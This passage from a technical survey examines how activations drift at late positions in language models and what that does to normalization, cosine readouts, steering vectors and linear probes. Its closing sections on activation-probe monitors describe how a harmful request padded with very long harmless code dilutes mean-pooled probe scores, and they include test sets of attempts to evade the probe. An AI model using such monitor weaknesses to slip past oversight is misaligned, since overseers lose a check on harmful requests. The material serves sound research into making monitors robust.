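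Looking up entry t/2.05 instead would avoid most of this error and would cover all 4,096 positions. With the fourfold extension, the ratio is 3.75 and the last entry corresponds to position 7,680, so the final 512 positions have no entry. The ratio also describes only the end of the old window. Using it at every position assumes that the stretching is even, which is probably not true for the first few tokens.

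Under dynamic scaling, the base depends on the length of the input, so the same position can have one mean in a 3,000-token input and another in an 8,000-token input. The table therefore needs an index for length as well as position.

Training the model after changing its base moves the activations again. *LongReD* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared original and extended versions of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 texts of 8,192 tokens, which fit within the original window. The table shows the average cosine between the two versions' activations at the same layer and position. Its last row is for an instruction-tuned version.

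| Extended window | RoPE base | Cosine after changing the base | Cosine after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 20 million | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 128K | 100 million | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 262K | 280 million | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Further training moves the activations back towards those of the original model, but not all the way. At a cosine of 0.94, two activations of equal length differ by 35% of that length. The figures compare individual activations, so they don't show how much of the difference lies in the per-position means. Still, the difference means that a table from the original model may be wrong even at positions inside the old window.

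### Replacing the means

Stretching the means by hand tests whether they cause the failure. Dong and colleagues did this in their NoPE model at a single early layer, the fourth, by changing each activation to

h_t − p_t + α p̂_t.

Here p_t is the measured mean at position t, p̂_t is the stretched mean, interpolated between the means inside the trained window, and α is a constant. They left the first four tokens unchanged. The table gives perplexity on books for this model and the one they trained from scratch.

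| NoPE model and change | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 6,144 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From TinyLlama, unmodified | 11.92 | >1,000 | >1,000 | >1,000 |
| From TinyLlama, means stretched 2 times | 13.54 | 15.58 | – | – |
| From TinyLlama, means stretched 5 times | 28.15 | 47.65 | 49.79 | 73.79 |
| From scratch, unmodified | 29.0 | 110.7 | 634.8 | 1,078.5 |
| From scratch, means stretched 2.5 times | 32.8 | 29.5 | – | – |
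| From scratch, means stretched 5 times | 57.4 | 50.8 | 40.0 | 44.2 |

The intervention adds a vector that depends on position but not on the text, and it does not change the number of attended tokens. It lowers perplexity at 4,096 tokens from above 1,000 to 15.58, which is strong evidence that much of this model's failure is caused by out-of-range means. The result in the second model makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to one training run.

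In this test, Dong and colleagues chose the layer, the amount of stretching and α partly by their effect on perplexity. The best α, which scales the shared mean along with the offsets, was 1.1 or 1.3 in one model and 0.8 in the other. The replacement also makes predictions worse inside the trained window, where the original means already occurred in training. A useful control would give every late position the same mean, taken from inside the window. If that worked equally well, the means would only need to stay within the range that occurred in training, and their order would not matter.

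A related intervention on the NoPE model with a 512-token attention window doubled the window and multiplied the attention scores by 1.1. This reduced perplexity at 4,096 tokens from 713.51 to 14.10. The wider window lets information from the start travel twice as far per layer, which should stretch the offsets.

Neither result settles the question for RoPE models, where unseen distances directly change the attention scores in every layer. Correcting the means at layer 4 would not remove those distances. Dynamic NTK scaling changes only the rotations, yet it lowered the RoPE model's perplexity at 4,096 tokens from above 1,000 to 10.45 and brought the means back into range. The unfamiliar rotations may therefore be the main cause of the shift in the means. Replacing the means in a RoPE model without changing its rotations would show how much harm the shifted means do on their own.

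### Rare positions inside long windows

A position inside the trained window can also be unfamiliar if it seldom occurred in training. In a full sequence of 2,048 tokens, a distance of d between tokens occurs 2,048 − d times, so distances of 1,536 or more make up only 6% of all pairs. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that shorter documents in the SlimPajama training corpus lower this share to under 5%. They found that Llama-3.1-8B, with a window of 128,000 tokens, retrieved facts much less reliably at distances above 90,000. Replacing rare distances with common ones, without retraining, raised the scores of two models with over 70 billion parameters by more than 10 points on long-context tests.

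*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument with a bound on how much training changes attention at a position. The bound is proportional to how often that position occurs. It doesn't account for weights being shared across positions, which means that training on common positions also changes attention at rare ones. Neither work measures the means or norms at rare positions.

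Packing short documents into long sequences does not necessarily expose a model to long-context activations. In *Short Data, Long Context*, the training sequences are 128,000 tokens long, but a mask prevents tokens from attending to other documents. Half the documents have fewer than about 470 words, and 99% have fewer than 5,000. Because RoPE depends only on the distance between tokens, a 500-token document at the end of such a sequence should have the same activations as it would at positions 0 to 499. This training would almost never produce the mean activation of a token that can attend to 100,000 earlier ones.

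The same mask complicates a comparison of that model before and after its long-sequence training. The difference between the two versions' hidden states did not grow towards the end of a 128,000-token input made of repeated 2,048-token segments. If the mask kept the segments from attending to one another, the difference would be flat anyway under RoPE. The comparison also uses a single input and reports distances between versions, so it doesn't show the mean, the average norm or the covariance at each position.

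For positions around 100,000, An and colleagues measured retrieval, and *Short Data, Long Context* compared activations on a single text. Neither tracks both the norm and the direction of the activations. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) measures both in a related architecture, causal linear attention, which summarizes all earlier rows of a table in a matrix of fixed size. Past the trained length of 1,000 rows, the norms of these matrices drifted apart between layers. Their directions also moved steadily away from those at 1,000 rows, most strongly in deep layers. Training with normalized matrices did not prevent the loss of accuracy, so the change in norm alone could not explain it. The same distinction between norm and direction applies to layer normalization in a transformer, although these matrices are not residual-stream activations.

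## Layer normalization and cosine readouts

Layer normalization gives every activation about the same length before a layer uses it, which cancels any drift that changes only the length. A mean offset also changes the activation's direction, and normalization keeps that change. A cosine readout also divides by the activation's length, so it too cancels drift in length but keeps changes in direction.

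### The two formulas

Write h_k for the kth coordinate of an activation with D coordinates. LayerNorm computes the average of the coordinates and their standard deviation,

m = (1/D) Σ_k h_k and σ = √[(1/D) Σ_k (h_k − m)² + ε],

and returns

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − m**1**)/σ + b.

Here **1** is the vector of ones, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The model learns the gains g and biases b in training and uses them for every token, but it computes m and σ separately for each token. *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced the method as an alternative to batch normalization, which computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each coordinate from many training examples.

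Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of m. Their version is

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √[(1/D) Σ_k h_k²] = ‖h‖/√D.

On two English–German translation tests, RMSNorm came within 0.2 points of LayerNorm on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The Llama models use RMSNorm. If every coordinate of the input vector h doubles, the output of LayerNorm or RMSNorm stays the same, apart from the effect of ε, the small constant in the denominator.

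### What centring removes

Researchers often call the subtraction of m "centring", which is easily confused with removing a mean offset. LayerNorm subtracts the same number, m, from every coordinate of a single activation, whereas removing a mean offset subtracts a separate number from each coordinate, estimated from activations at the same position in many texts.

Adding the offset (1, −1, 1, −1) to the activation (5, 1, 3, −1) leaves the activation's mean coordinate at 2. LayerNorm's centring gives (3, −1, 1, −3) without the offset and (4, −2, 2, −4) with it, so centring removes none of the offset.

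Centring can remove only the component of an offset along the vector of ones, as Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) show in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average 1/4,096 of its squared length along that vector. The learned biases cannot remove the offset either, because they add the same vector at every position. This shifts the global mean but leaves the differences between positions unchanged.

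Gupta and colleagues also measured how much centring removes from real activations by running a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models. The table gives averages over layers, with standard deviations for the norms.

| Model | Normalization | Angle to the vector of ones | Norm before | Norm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.5° | 237 ± 37 | 21.4 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 89.6° | 812 ± 40 | 6.7 ± 0.3 |
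| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 89.9° | 78 ± 13 | 46.0 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.7° | 111 ± 30 | 49.4 ± 1.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.3° | 216 ± 25 | 79.7 ± 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 89.5° | 44 ± 20 | 26.2 ± 0.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 90.0° | 12 ± 3 | 29.5 ± 0.6 |

At 101.5 degrees, the component along the vector of ones accounts for 4% of the squared length. In the other LayerNorm models, it accounts for about 0.1%. LayerNorm and RMSNorm do nearly the same thing for these models, so the rest of the algebra can use the simpler RMSNorm.

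The last two columns show how well normalization evens out the norms. In Llama-3-8B, the standard deviation falls from 26% of the average norm to 2%. Without the learned gains, the norm after normalization would be √4,096, or 64, but the gains reduce it to 29.5. These figures pool all positions, so they do not show whether the norm drifts along the sequence.

### The cosine as a normalized dot product

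Let s be a concept direction of length 1. With all gains equal to 1 and ε negligible, RMSNorm multiplies h by √D/‖h‖, so

s · RMSNorm(h) = √D (s·h)/‖h‖ = √D cos(h, s).

The cosine readout equals the dot product with the normalized activation, up to a constant factor of √D, so drift changes both by the same percentage. A linear probe on normalized activations, with weights w and bias b, has the score √D ‖w‖ cos(h, w) + b, so it also applies a threshold to a cosine.

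Learned gains change the direction but not the form of the result. The gains can move from the activation to the concept direction,

s · RMSNorm(h) = √D ‖g ⊙ s‖ cos(h, g ⊙ s),

which is a cosine with a reweighted direction. The difference between s and g ⊙ s can be large. In Gupta and colleagues' measurements, the normalization before attention rotates activations by an average of 20 degrees in Llama-3-8B and 49 degrees in GPT-Neo. RMSNorm's division cannot rotate a vector, so in Llama the whole rotation comes from the gains. A direction fitted on raw activations may therefore read something else when a researcher applies it to normalized ones.

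LayerNorm also centres the activation, which *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes as a projection onto the plane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. The readout is then the cosine between the projected activation and the projected direction s. If the coordinates of s already sum to zero, centring changes only the denominator of the cosine. In GPT-2 XL, which has the largest component along the vector of ones, this raises the cosine by about 2%.

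### A growing offset and an unchanged concept

Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along the concept direction s, other content of norm 6, and a mean offset of length 3, all perpendicular to each other. Its norm is √(4 + 36 + 9) = 7, and its cosine with s is 2/7, or 0.286. If the offset grows to 9 at a later position and nothing else changes, the norm rises to √(4 + 36 + 81) = 11 and the cosine falls to 2/11, or 0.182.

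The concept is just as strong as before, and the dot product h·s is still 2. The cosine has fallen by 36% because the offset increases the norm of h in its denominator.

If the offset is not quite perpendicular to s, it also contributes to the numerator. For example, the cosine between the offset and s might be 0.1, with the other content still perpendicular to both.

| Offset length | Dot product, concept absent | Dot product, concept present | Cosine, concept absent | Cosine, concept present | Gap between cosines |
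|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.045 | 0.325 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.083 | 0.260 | 0.18 |

The cosine reading rises when the concept is absent and falls when it is present, so the gap shrinks by over a third. Both dot-product readings rise by 0.6, so the gap between them stays at 2. A threshold set at early positions can fail for either readout, though for different reasons.

A perpendicular offset lowers the cosine more the longer it is relative to the rest of the activation. Compared with no offset, the cosine is 0.5% lower when the offset is a tenth as long as the rest, 11% lower when it is half as long, and 29% lower when it is equally long. Drift much smaller than the content is therefore unlikely to spoil a cosine readout through the denominator alone.

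Dividing by the norm is the right correction when the whole activation scales by a single factor, because the dot product then scales by that factor while the cosine stays the same. The choice between the dot product and the cosine therefore depends on whether the whole activation scales or only one component grows. Both cases can produce the same curve of norm against position.

### What the next layer receives

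The fall in the cosine also means that the model's own layers receive less of the concept. In a pre-layernorm model with 4,096 coordinates and unit gains, the concept's component in the normalized copy falls from 18.3 to 11.6 in the first example, while the component along the offset rises from 27 to 52. A query, key or feed-forward neuron that responds linearly to the concept therefore receives 36% less input from it.

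This does not necessarily weaken the model's use of the concept. The feed-forward networks are nonlinear and could have learned to compensate for the offset at positions within the trained window, but they were not trained on positions beyond it. Restoring an activation's length does not restore the share of it that carries content, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with normalized attention outputs.

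Attention computes both keys and values from the normalized copy of an activation, so the values that later tokens receive depend on the activation's direction, not its length.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured how one component of the residual stream can weaken the rest through normalization. The unembedding matrix turns the final normalized activation into one score for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions have almost no effect on these scores. A few neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, write almost entirely in these directions. This increases the stream's norm, so the final LayerNorm shrinks everything else and the scores move closer together. The model becomes less confident, but its top prediction rarely changes.

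To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set individual neurons to their average values over 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the LayerNorm denominator free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing the denominator made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect on the model's loss, and in some cases most of it. The team found entropy neurons in five model families, including Llama 2 and Gemma.

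Other work supports this mechanism but also shows exceptions. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had earlier reported that an entropy neuron raises the LayerNorm denominator and dampens the other components. It also describes a neuron with the opposite effect, and cases where activating an entropy neuron made predictions more confident. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) identifies a direction that affects confidence through RMSNorm.

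A positional offset in the ignored directions would have the same effect. Suppose one token's score is 3 higher than another's, which makes it 20 times as likely. If such an offset raises the norm from 7 to 11, the difference in scores shrinks to 1.9 and the ratio of probabilities to 6.7. None of these studies compares early and late positions, so a loss of confidence from positional drift remains an inference. The loss may be small in GPT-2, since Song and Zhong found that the relative size of the offsets drops to 0.075 at the last layer.

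Ordinary model components also affect the output by changing the residual-stream norm. Direct logit attribution, a common way to estimate an attention head's direct effect on the output, keeps the LayerNorm denominator fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the true direct effects in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model without LayerNorm's division, the error was zero.

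To produce that version, they replaced σ with a fixed number in one normalization step at a time and trained the model further after each replacement. For GPT-2 XL, the final loss on ordinary web text was 0.03 higher than that of a model with the same amount of further training. With σ fixed, a perpendicular offset does not weaken the concept, and the raw dot product is a better description than the cosine of what the next layer receives.

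Baroni and colleagues also added a training penalty that kept the standard deviation of the final activation similar across positions. The loss may therefore be small because GPT-2 learned to avoid norm differences that it could no longer correct by rescaling each token separately, not because it tolerates them.

### Steering vectors of fixed length

Steering adds a concept direction to the activations to change the model's output. Aparin and Gaintseva describe the standard method as adding the same vector at every generated token. The vector's effect on the next layer depends on the activation's norm, because normalization follows the addition.

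Adding a vector of length 5 along s to the activations from the example without the concept and with a perpendicular offset raises the cosine from 0 to 0.60 at the early position, where the norm is 6.7. At the late position, where the norm is 10.8, the same vector raises the cosine only to 0.42, and reaching 0.60 would require a vector of length 8.1.

Recent steering papers correct for the norm, mainly to make results comparable between layers and models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports intervention strength relative to the average norm of the residual stream at the steered layer. Because this is one average for the whole layer, the added vector has the same length at early and late tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva tune fixed-strength methods until the average concept score reaches a target. If norms drift, tokens with small norms would then exceed the target and tokens with large norms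 would fall short of it.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales the vector to each activation,

h_new = h + α ‖h‖ v,

where v has length 1 and α is the strength, between 0 and 1. If v is perpendicular to h, the new cosine is α/√(1 + α²) at every position. With α = 0.5, it is 0.45 whether the norm is 7 or 11. This corrects for norm drift, but not for an offset that already points partly along v. It also adds a very long vector at the first token if the intervention covers the whole prompt. For a first token of norm 594, α = 0.5 means an addition of length 297, which may disturb the attention sink. None of the three papers reports how the effect of steering changes with position.

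### Outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa

Researchers also use the cosine to compare two activations, for example to judge whether two words have similar meanings. A shared offset can raise this cosine. Suppose the activations of two unrelated texts have content vectors of norm 6 that are perpendicular to each other and to a shared offset. Their cosine is 9/45, or 0.20, if the offset has norm 3, and 81/117, or 0.69, if it has norm 9. An offset that grows with position would therefore lower the cosine with a concept direction while making unrelated late tokens look more alike.

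A single large coordinate is enough to produce high cosine similarities. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) found such coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa, a related bidirectional model, using 10,000 sentences from each of two datasets. In BERT, coordinate 557 has the lowest value in 97% of activations. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 has the highest value in all activations, and coordinate 77 has the lowest in 88%.

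These coordinates dominate the cosine. In RoBERTa, the average cosine between randomly chosen words was above 0.5 in all layers after the first. When Luo and colleagues set the outlier coordinates to zero, the average fell close to zero in both BERT and RoBERTa. On one set of sentence pairs, the change also raised the cosine's rank correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.59 to 0.63 for BERT and from 0.57 to 0.61 for RoBERTa.

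The same change altered the accuracy of linear classifiers by at most half a percentage point across three sentiment tasks. A trained classifier can give an uninformative coordinate little weight, which a cosine between activations cannot do because it has no adjustable weights.

Luo and colleagues trace the outliers to the learned position vectors. At BERT's input, coordinate 557 is an outlier only in the vector for the first position, but after the first LayerNorm it is an outlier at nearly every token. The LayerNorm gain for this coordinate is among the six largest in each of the first ten layers. They propose that the gains and biases reproduce the outlier at all tokens and that the residual stream then passes it on to later layers.

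This explanation relies on the design of older models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which normalize the stream itself after each addition, so the gains and biases change the stream directly. In a pre-layernorm model, they change only the copy passed to each layer, so an outlier in the stream must come from elsewhere.

Luo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict a token's position and measured each coordinate's contribution as the absolute value of its weight times its value. The outlier coordinates contributed the most. This is weak evidence that they carry position information, because a large value raises the contribution even if it is the same at every position. The probe also had no constant term, and a large, nearly constant coordinate can serve as one.

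In a more direct test, they trained RoBERTa from scratch on Wikipedia with and without position vectors. One coordinate had the highest value in 83% of activations in the model with position vectors, while the other model had no such outlier. But the model without position vectors predicted words far worse, with a perplexity of 354 against 4.3. The outliers may appear only in a model that has learned to use context, and position vectors may matter only because this kind of model can't learn to do so without them.

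Multilingual BERT complicates the explanation further. It has position vectors and a training procedure similar to English BERT's, but *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) reports no major outlier coordinate in its last layer. Unrelated words still had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to 0.27, depending on the language. The largest contribution of a single coordinate to this average was 0.041, compared with 0.385 in English BERT.

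Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that position vectors cannot be responsible for outliers, but their result shows only that position vectors do not always produce one. The RoBERTa experiment tested whether an outlier can arise without position vectors, a question their result leaves open.

The multilingual result also depends on the setup. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, did find outliers in multilingual BERT. They used the cased version, while Rajaee and Pilehvar used the uncased one. They also averaged the activations over each sentence, which makes their test for outliers more sensitive.

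The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. In layer 8, Hämmerl and colleagues found that one coordinate contributed 0.39 to an average cosine of 0.73, and another contributed 0.16. In the last layer, which Rajaee and Pilehvar examined, they found that no coordinate contributed more than 0.03, so both studies agree that none dominates there. Hämmerl and colleagues draw no conclusion about position vectors.

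None of these outlier studies measures drift at late positions. Luo and colleagues tested position on sentences of fewer than 300 tokens, and the outliers occur at nearly every position. A value that is the same at every position is part of the global mean, even if a position vector first produced it. The multilingual studies do not compare positions. The same algebra still applies to drift, because a large shared component dominates a cosine whether it is constant or grows with position.

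### First-token spikes in a pooled measure

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* provides newer evidence, from 2026, that a few unusual norms can distort a similarity measure. It estimates how many distinct states the stream passes through in a model with L layers. For each of 10,000 web passages, it averages the activations over all tokens at each layer. It then computes ρ(k), the average similarity between layers k apart, and combines these values into

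D_eff = L / [1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/L) ρ(k)].

D_eff is 1 if all layers are identical and L if they are unrelated. If each layer adds an equally large and completely new contribution to the stream, D_eff is 2L/(L + 1), which is just under 2. The table shows how far models fall below 2L/(L + 1), as a percentage of that value. The last column gives the results when every token's activation is scaled to length 1 before averaging.

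| Model | Largest first-token norm, relative to other tokens | Gap, ordinary average (%) | Gap, tokens scaled to length 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 times | 23.9 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 times | 21.1 | 42.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 42 times | 23.7 | 38.4 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 11 times | −17.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.5 times | 31.4 | 44.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 times | 41.2 | 41.1 |

Scaling the tokens nearly doubles the gap for Llama and Mistral and reverses its sign for Gemma. It makes almost no difference for OLMo-2-7B, which has no large spike. In Llama, using only the second token of each passage instead of an average gives a similar gap, 41.0%. This is consistent with the spike being the cause but doesn't isolate its effect, because the test also discards all later tokens.

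The size of the spike does not predict how much the gap changes. Gemma's gap changes by 51 points with a spike 11 times the usual norm, while Llama's changes by 17 points with a spike 310 times the usual norm. Qwen3.5-27B's gap changes by 13 points with only a small spike. Scaling changes the weight of every token in the average, so part of the change may come from norm differences among ordinary tokens.

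Passage length may matter too. The similarity measure subtracts the average over passages, which would cancel an identical opening token if all passages had the same length. If lengths differ, the token can still affect the result because it makes up a larger share of a short passage's own average than of a long one's.

Gemma 3 has extra normalization steps that affect the spike's influence. It normalizes the outputs of attention and the feed-forward networks before adding them to the stream, and it also normalizes queries and keys. Switching off query and key normalization in the trained 12-billion-parameter model lowered the gap from −17% to −47%. An untrained 4-billion-parameter version had a gap of about 44% with or without that step. The anomaly therefore develops during training, and query and key normalization seems to limit it.

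This study examines the first token and provides no direct evidence about late positions. Gradual norm drift would distort a pooled average in a similar but milder way, by giving longer activations more weight. In the two-position example, the late activation would count 57% more than the early one. Scaling each activation to length 1 would equalize their weights, but the offset would still grow from 43% of the activation's length at the early position to 82% at the late one.

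## Errors in linear probes at late positions

A linear probe does not divide by the activation's norm, so the effect of drift on its score is simpler to calculate than for a cosine. The average score at position t is w·p_t + b. If the probe's training activations have mean p_train, the average score at position t differs from the average in training by

w·(p_t − p_train).

The constant b cancels in the difference between average probe scores at late and early positions, so the difference depends only on drift along w. This difference is an error only if the content at the two positions is comparable. If the concept is more common at late positions, the average score should be higher there, so the calculation needs separate averages for texts with and without the concept.

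### Shift, scale and direction

Let n_t be the average activation at position t for texts without the concept, and n_t + c_t the average for texts with it. The vector c_t is then the concept direction at that position. The average scores of the two classes are

w·n_t + b and w·n_t + w·c_t + b.

If n_t moves along w while c_t stays the same, the scores of both classes shift by the same amount. If the gap w·c_t and the spread of the scores change by the same factor, the scale of the scores changes. If c_t turns away from w, the gap shrinks relative to the spread and the classes overlap more.

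When the whole activation h grows, the probe's scores, w·h + b, change in scale and usually shift too, because b stays fixed. For example, if w·h averages 5 for texts without the concept and b is −5, their average score is 0. If every activation grows by 10%, that average rises to 0.5.

Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. The table shows the effect of each error when scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. At early positions, the average score is 0 without the concept and 3 with it, and a threshold of 3.09 gives 0.1% false positives. For the pooled AUROC, half the texts in each class come from early positions and half from late ones.

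| Change at late positions | AUROC, late only | AUROC, pooled | False positives, late (%) | Concept detected, late (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.10 | 46 |
| All scores 0.5 higher | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.48 | 66 |
| All scores 0.5 lower | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.02 | 28 |
| All scores 2 higher | 0.983 | 0.932 | 13.8 | 97 |
| All scores doubled | 0.983 | 0.968 | 6.1 | 93 |
| Concept direction turned by 60° | 0.856 | 0.919 | 0.10 | 6 |

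Shifting or rescaling a probe's scores doesn't change their ranking at any one position, but a rotated direction makes that ranking worse. All three lower the AUROC pooled across positions, sometimes only slightly. A shift of half a standard deviation raises false positives almost fivefold but lowers the pooled AUROC by only 0.003, so a study that reports only AUROC can miss the shift.

Shifts in opposite directions do not cancel. If half the late positions shift up by 0.5 and half shift down by 0.5, the false-positive rate is 0.25%, because the upward shift raises the rate much more than the downward shift lowers it.

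Any bias that the context adds equally to two probe scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other. *Telling FIBS* (2026) starts the model's answer with "Yes." in one run and "No." in another, and uses the difference between the two probe scores. This does not correct errors that occur because the feature's direction has rotated away from the probe's.

Comparing the original probe with one refitted at the late position can reveal that the best probe direction has rotated. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truthfulness probes, recommends reporting both probes before concluding that a representation has changed. If the refitted probe has a much higher AUROC at that position, the best weights there are different. Position may not be the cause, since a conversation can also change how a model represents a concept.

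### Position in the training data

Training can itself make a probe sensitive to position. Suppose a researcher uses the difference between the class means as the probe's weights, and the examples with the concept come from later positions than those without it. If the concept direction c is the same everywhere, the weights are

w = c + (o₊ − o₋),

where o₊ and o₋ are the average mean offsets at the positions of the positive and negative examples.

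For example, suppose the concept adds 2 to the first coordinate, and the second coordinate averages 0 at the positions of the negative examples and 1 at those of the positive examples. The weights are then (2, 1). With b = 0, an early text scores 0 without the concept and 4 with it. If the second coordinate keeps rising with position, a text without the concept also scores 4 once that coordinate reaches 4.

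Test examples with the same arrangement would hide the problem and make the probe look better, because position helps to separate the classes. The remedy is to make the label independent of position, as *Shifting Mechanisms* does by placing objects at random in its lists.

When researchers cannot choose the positions, they can measure how well position alone predicts the label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for activations from step-by-step reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled it by whether the model answered correctly. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could guess the label from position.

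Averaged over 25 tasks, the probes had an AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. As a control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other link between label and activation. Probes trained on the shuffled labels reached only 0.552 and 0.532. Position therefore explains little of the average result, though it matters more in some tasks. On multistep arithmetic in Llama, the control probe reached 0.70 and the original probe 0.88.

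A second control assigned each position a random label, shared by all activations at that position. Its AUROC was 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, so the activations contain some position information that a linear probe can use. Both controls pool all positions, so subtracting their AUROC from the real probe's does not give the AUROC at a single position. The probes trained on activations from the whole chain of reasoning, up to 400 tokens, so the results do not show whether a probe trained only on early positions would work at later ones.

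*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a similar null result for small models trained on three formal tasks, including parity and nested brackets. Its control swaps whole label sequences between inputs, which preserves any relation between label and position. The control probes stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy achievable from position alone, while the real probes reached 94% to 100%.

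### When orthogonality protects a probe

Only drift along a probe's weight vector w shifts its score. Even if position and content are nearly orthogonal, as Song and Zhong report, drift can still have a component along w, because w need not point along the concept direction. Mehrafarin and Konstas note that a linear classifier also uses its weights to cancel noise.

Suppose a probe reads two coordinates. The concept adds 2 to the first, and other content adds noise to both, with a standard deviation of 1 in each and a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second coordinate removes some of the noise it shares with the first. With these weights, the concept still raises the score by 2, but the standard deviation of the score is 0.6 instead of the 1 it would be using the first coordinate alone.

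Drift of 0.5 along the second coordinate, which is perpendicular to the concept, still lowers the score by 0.4, or two thirds of a standard deviation. A difference-of-means probe has no weight on that coordinate, so the drift would not affect it.

A probe is better protected from drift when the drift is perpendicular to every direction in which the training activations vary, because a standard penalty on large weights then gives the drift direction no weight. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where the first coordinate is always 6 in training, such a penalty would give k = 0, which still works at late positions. Training on many positions also helps if the labels are independent of position, because the probe can then learn to treat drift as noise.

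A long mean offset may shift a probe's score substantially even if it is nearly orthogonal to the probe's weight vector. For a weight vector of length 1, an offset of length 20 with a cosine of 0.05 to that vector shifts the score by 1, which is half a standard deviation if the scores have a standard deviation of 2.

Song and Zhong compute their cosines between the position terms and averages over whole texts. This comparison leaves out the remainder, where a concept that appears at only a few tokens would mostly lie.

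### Pooling scores over many tokens

A monitor that classifies whole texts has to combine information from many tokens into one score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several ways to do this, including the mean, the maximum, the score at the last token, and the largest mean over a short window.

The effect of drift on a probe's score for a whole text depends on how the token scores are combined. A last-token score includes the shift at the final position, while a mean includes the average shift over the text. If the shift grows linearly from zero, the mean is shifted half as much as the last-token score. A maximum tends to select tokens at positions where drift has raised the scores.

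Even without drift, text length can also cause errors when a probe's scores are averaged over tokens. Suppose each token of a request for help with a cyberattack scores 5 and every other token scores −1. A 1,000-token request has a mean score of 5. If 900,000 tokens of harmless code follow it, the mean falls to −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution but produces more false positives in longer texts, because each additional token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If scores are independent and normally distributed, limiting false positives to 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token texts requires a threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, which about one token in a million exceeds. At 900,000 tokens, the same threshold flags 59% of harmless texts. Scores within a real text are correlated, which makes the increase smaller.

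Drift can add to this effect. An upward shift of half a standard deviation would raise the share of tokens above that threshold about tenfold, to 11 in a million.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 3,200 prompts that were mostly short attacks and short harmless requests. They made long test prompts by combining a request with code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attack prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

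They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They chose the threshold to minimize a weighted error that counted a false positive on an ordinary harmless prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. The last column of the table gives this error over all the test sets, which also include conversations and attempts to evade the probe.

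| Design | Training prompts | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Short harmless prompts flagged (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | Short | 99.13 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 6.18 |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | Short | 1.73 | 13.55 | 1.01 | 8.63 |
| Attention-weighted mean | Short | 87.88 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.53 |
| Attention-weighted mean | Short and long | 1.34 | 1.17 | 0.6 | 2.38 |
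| Attention over 10-token windows, maximum in use | Short | 1.73 | 1.85 | 0.5 | 2.50 |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | Short | 4.76 | 1.72 | 0.1 | 2.53 |
| Maximum in training and use, 20 heads | Short | 0.0 | 82.14 | 1.12 | 38.14 |

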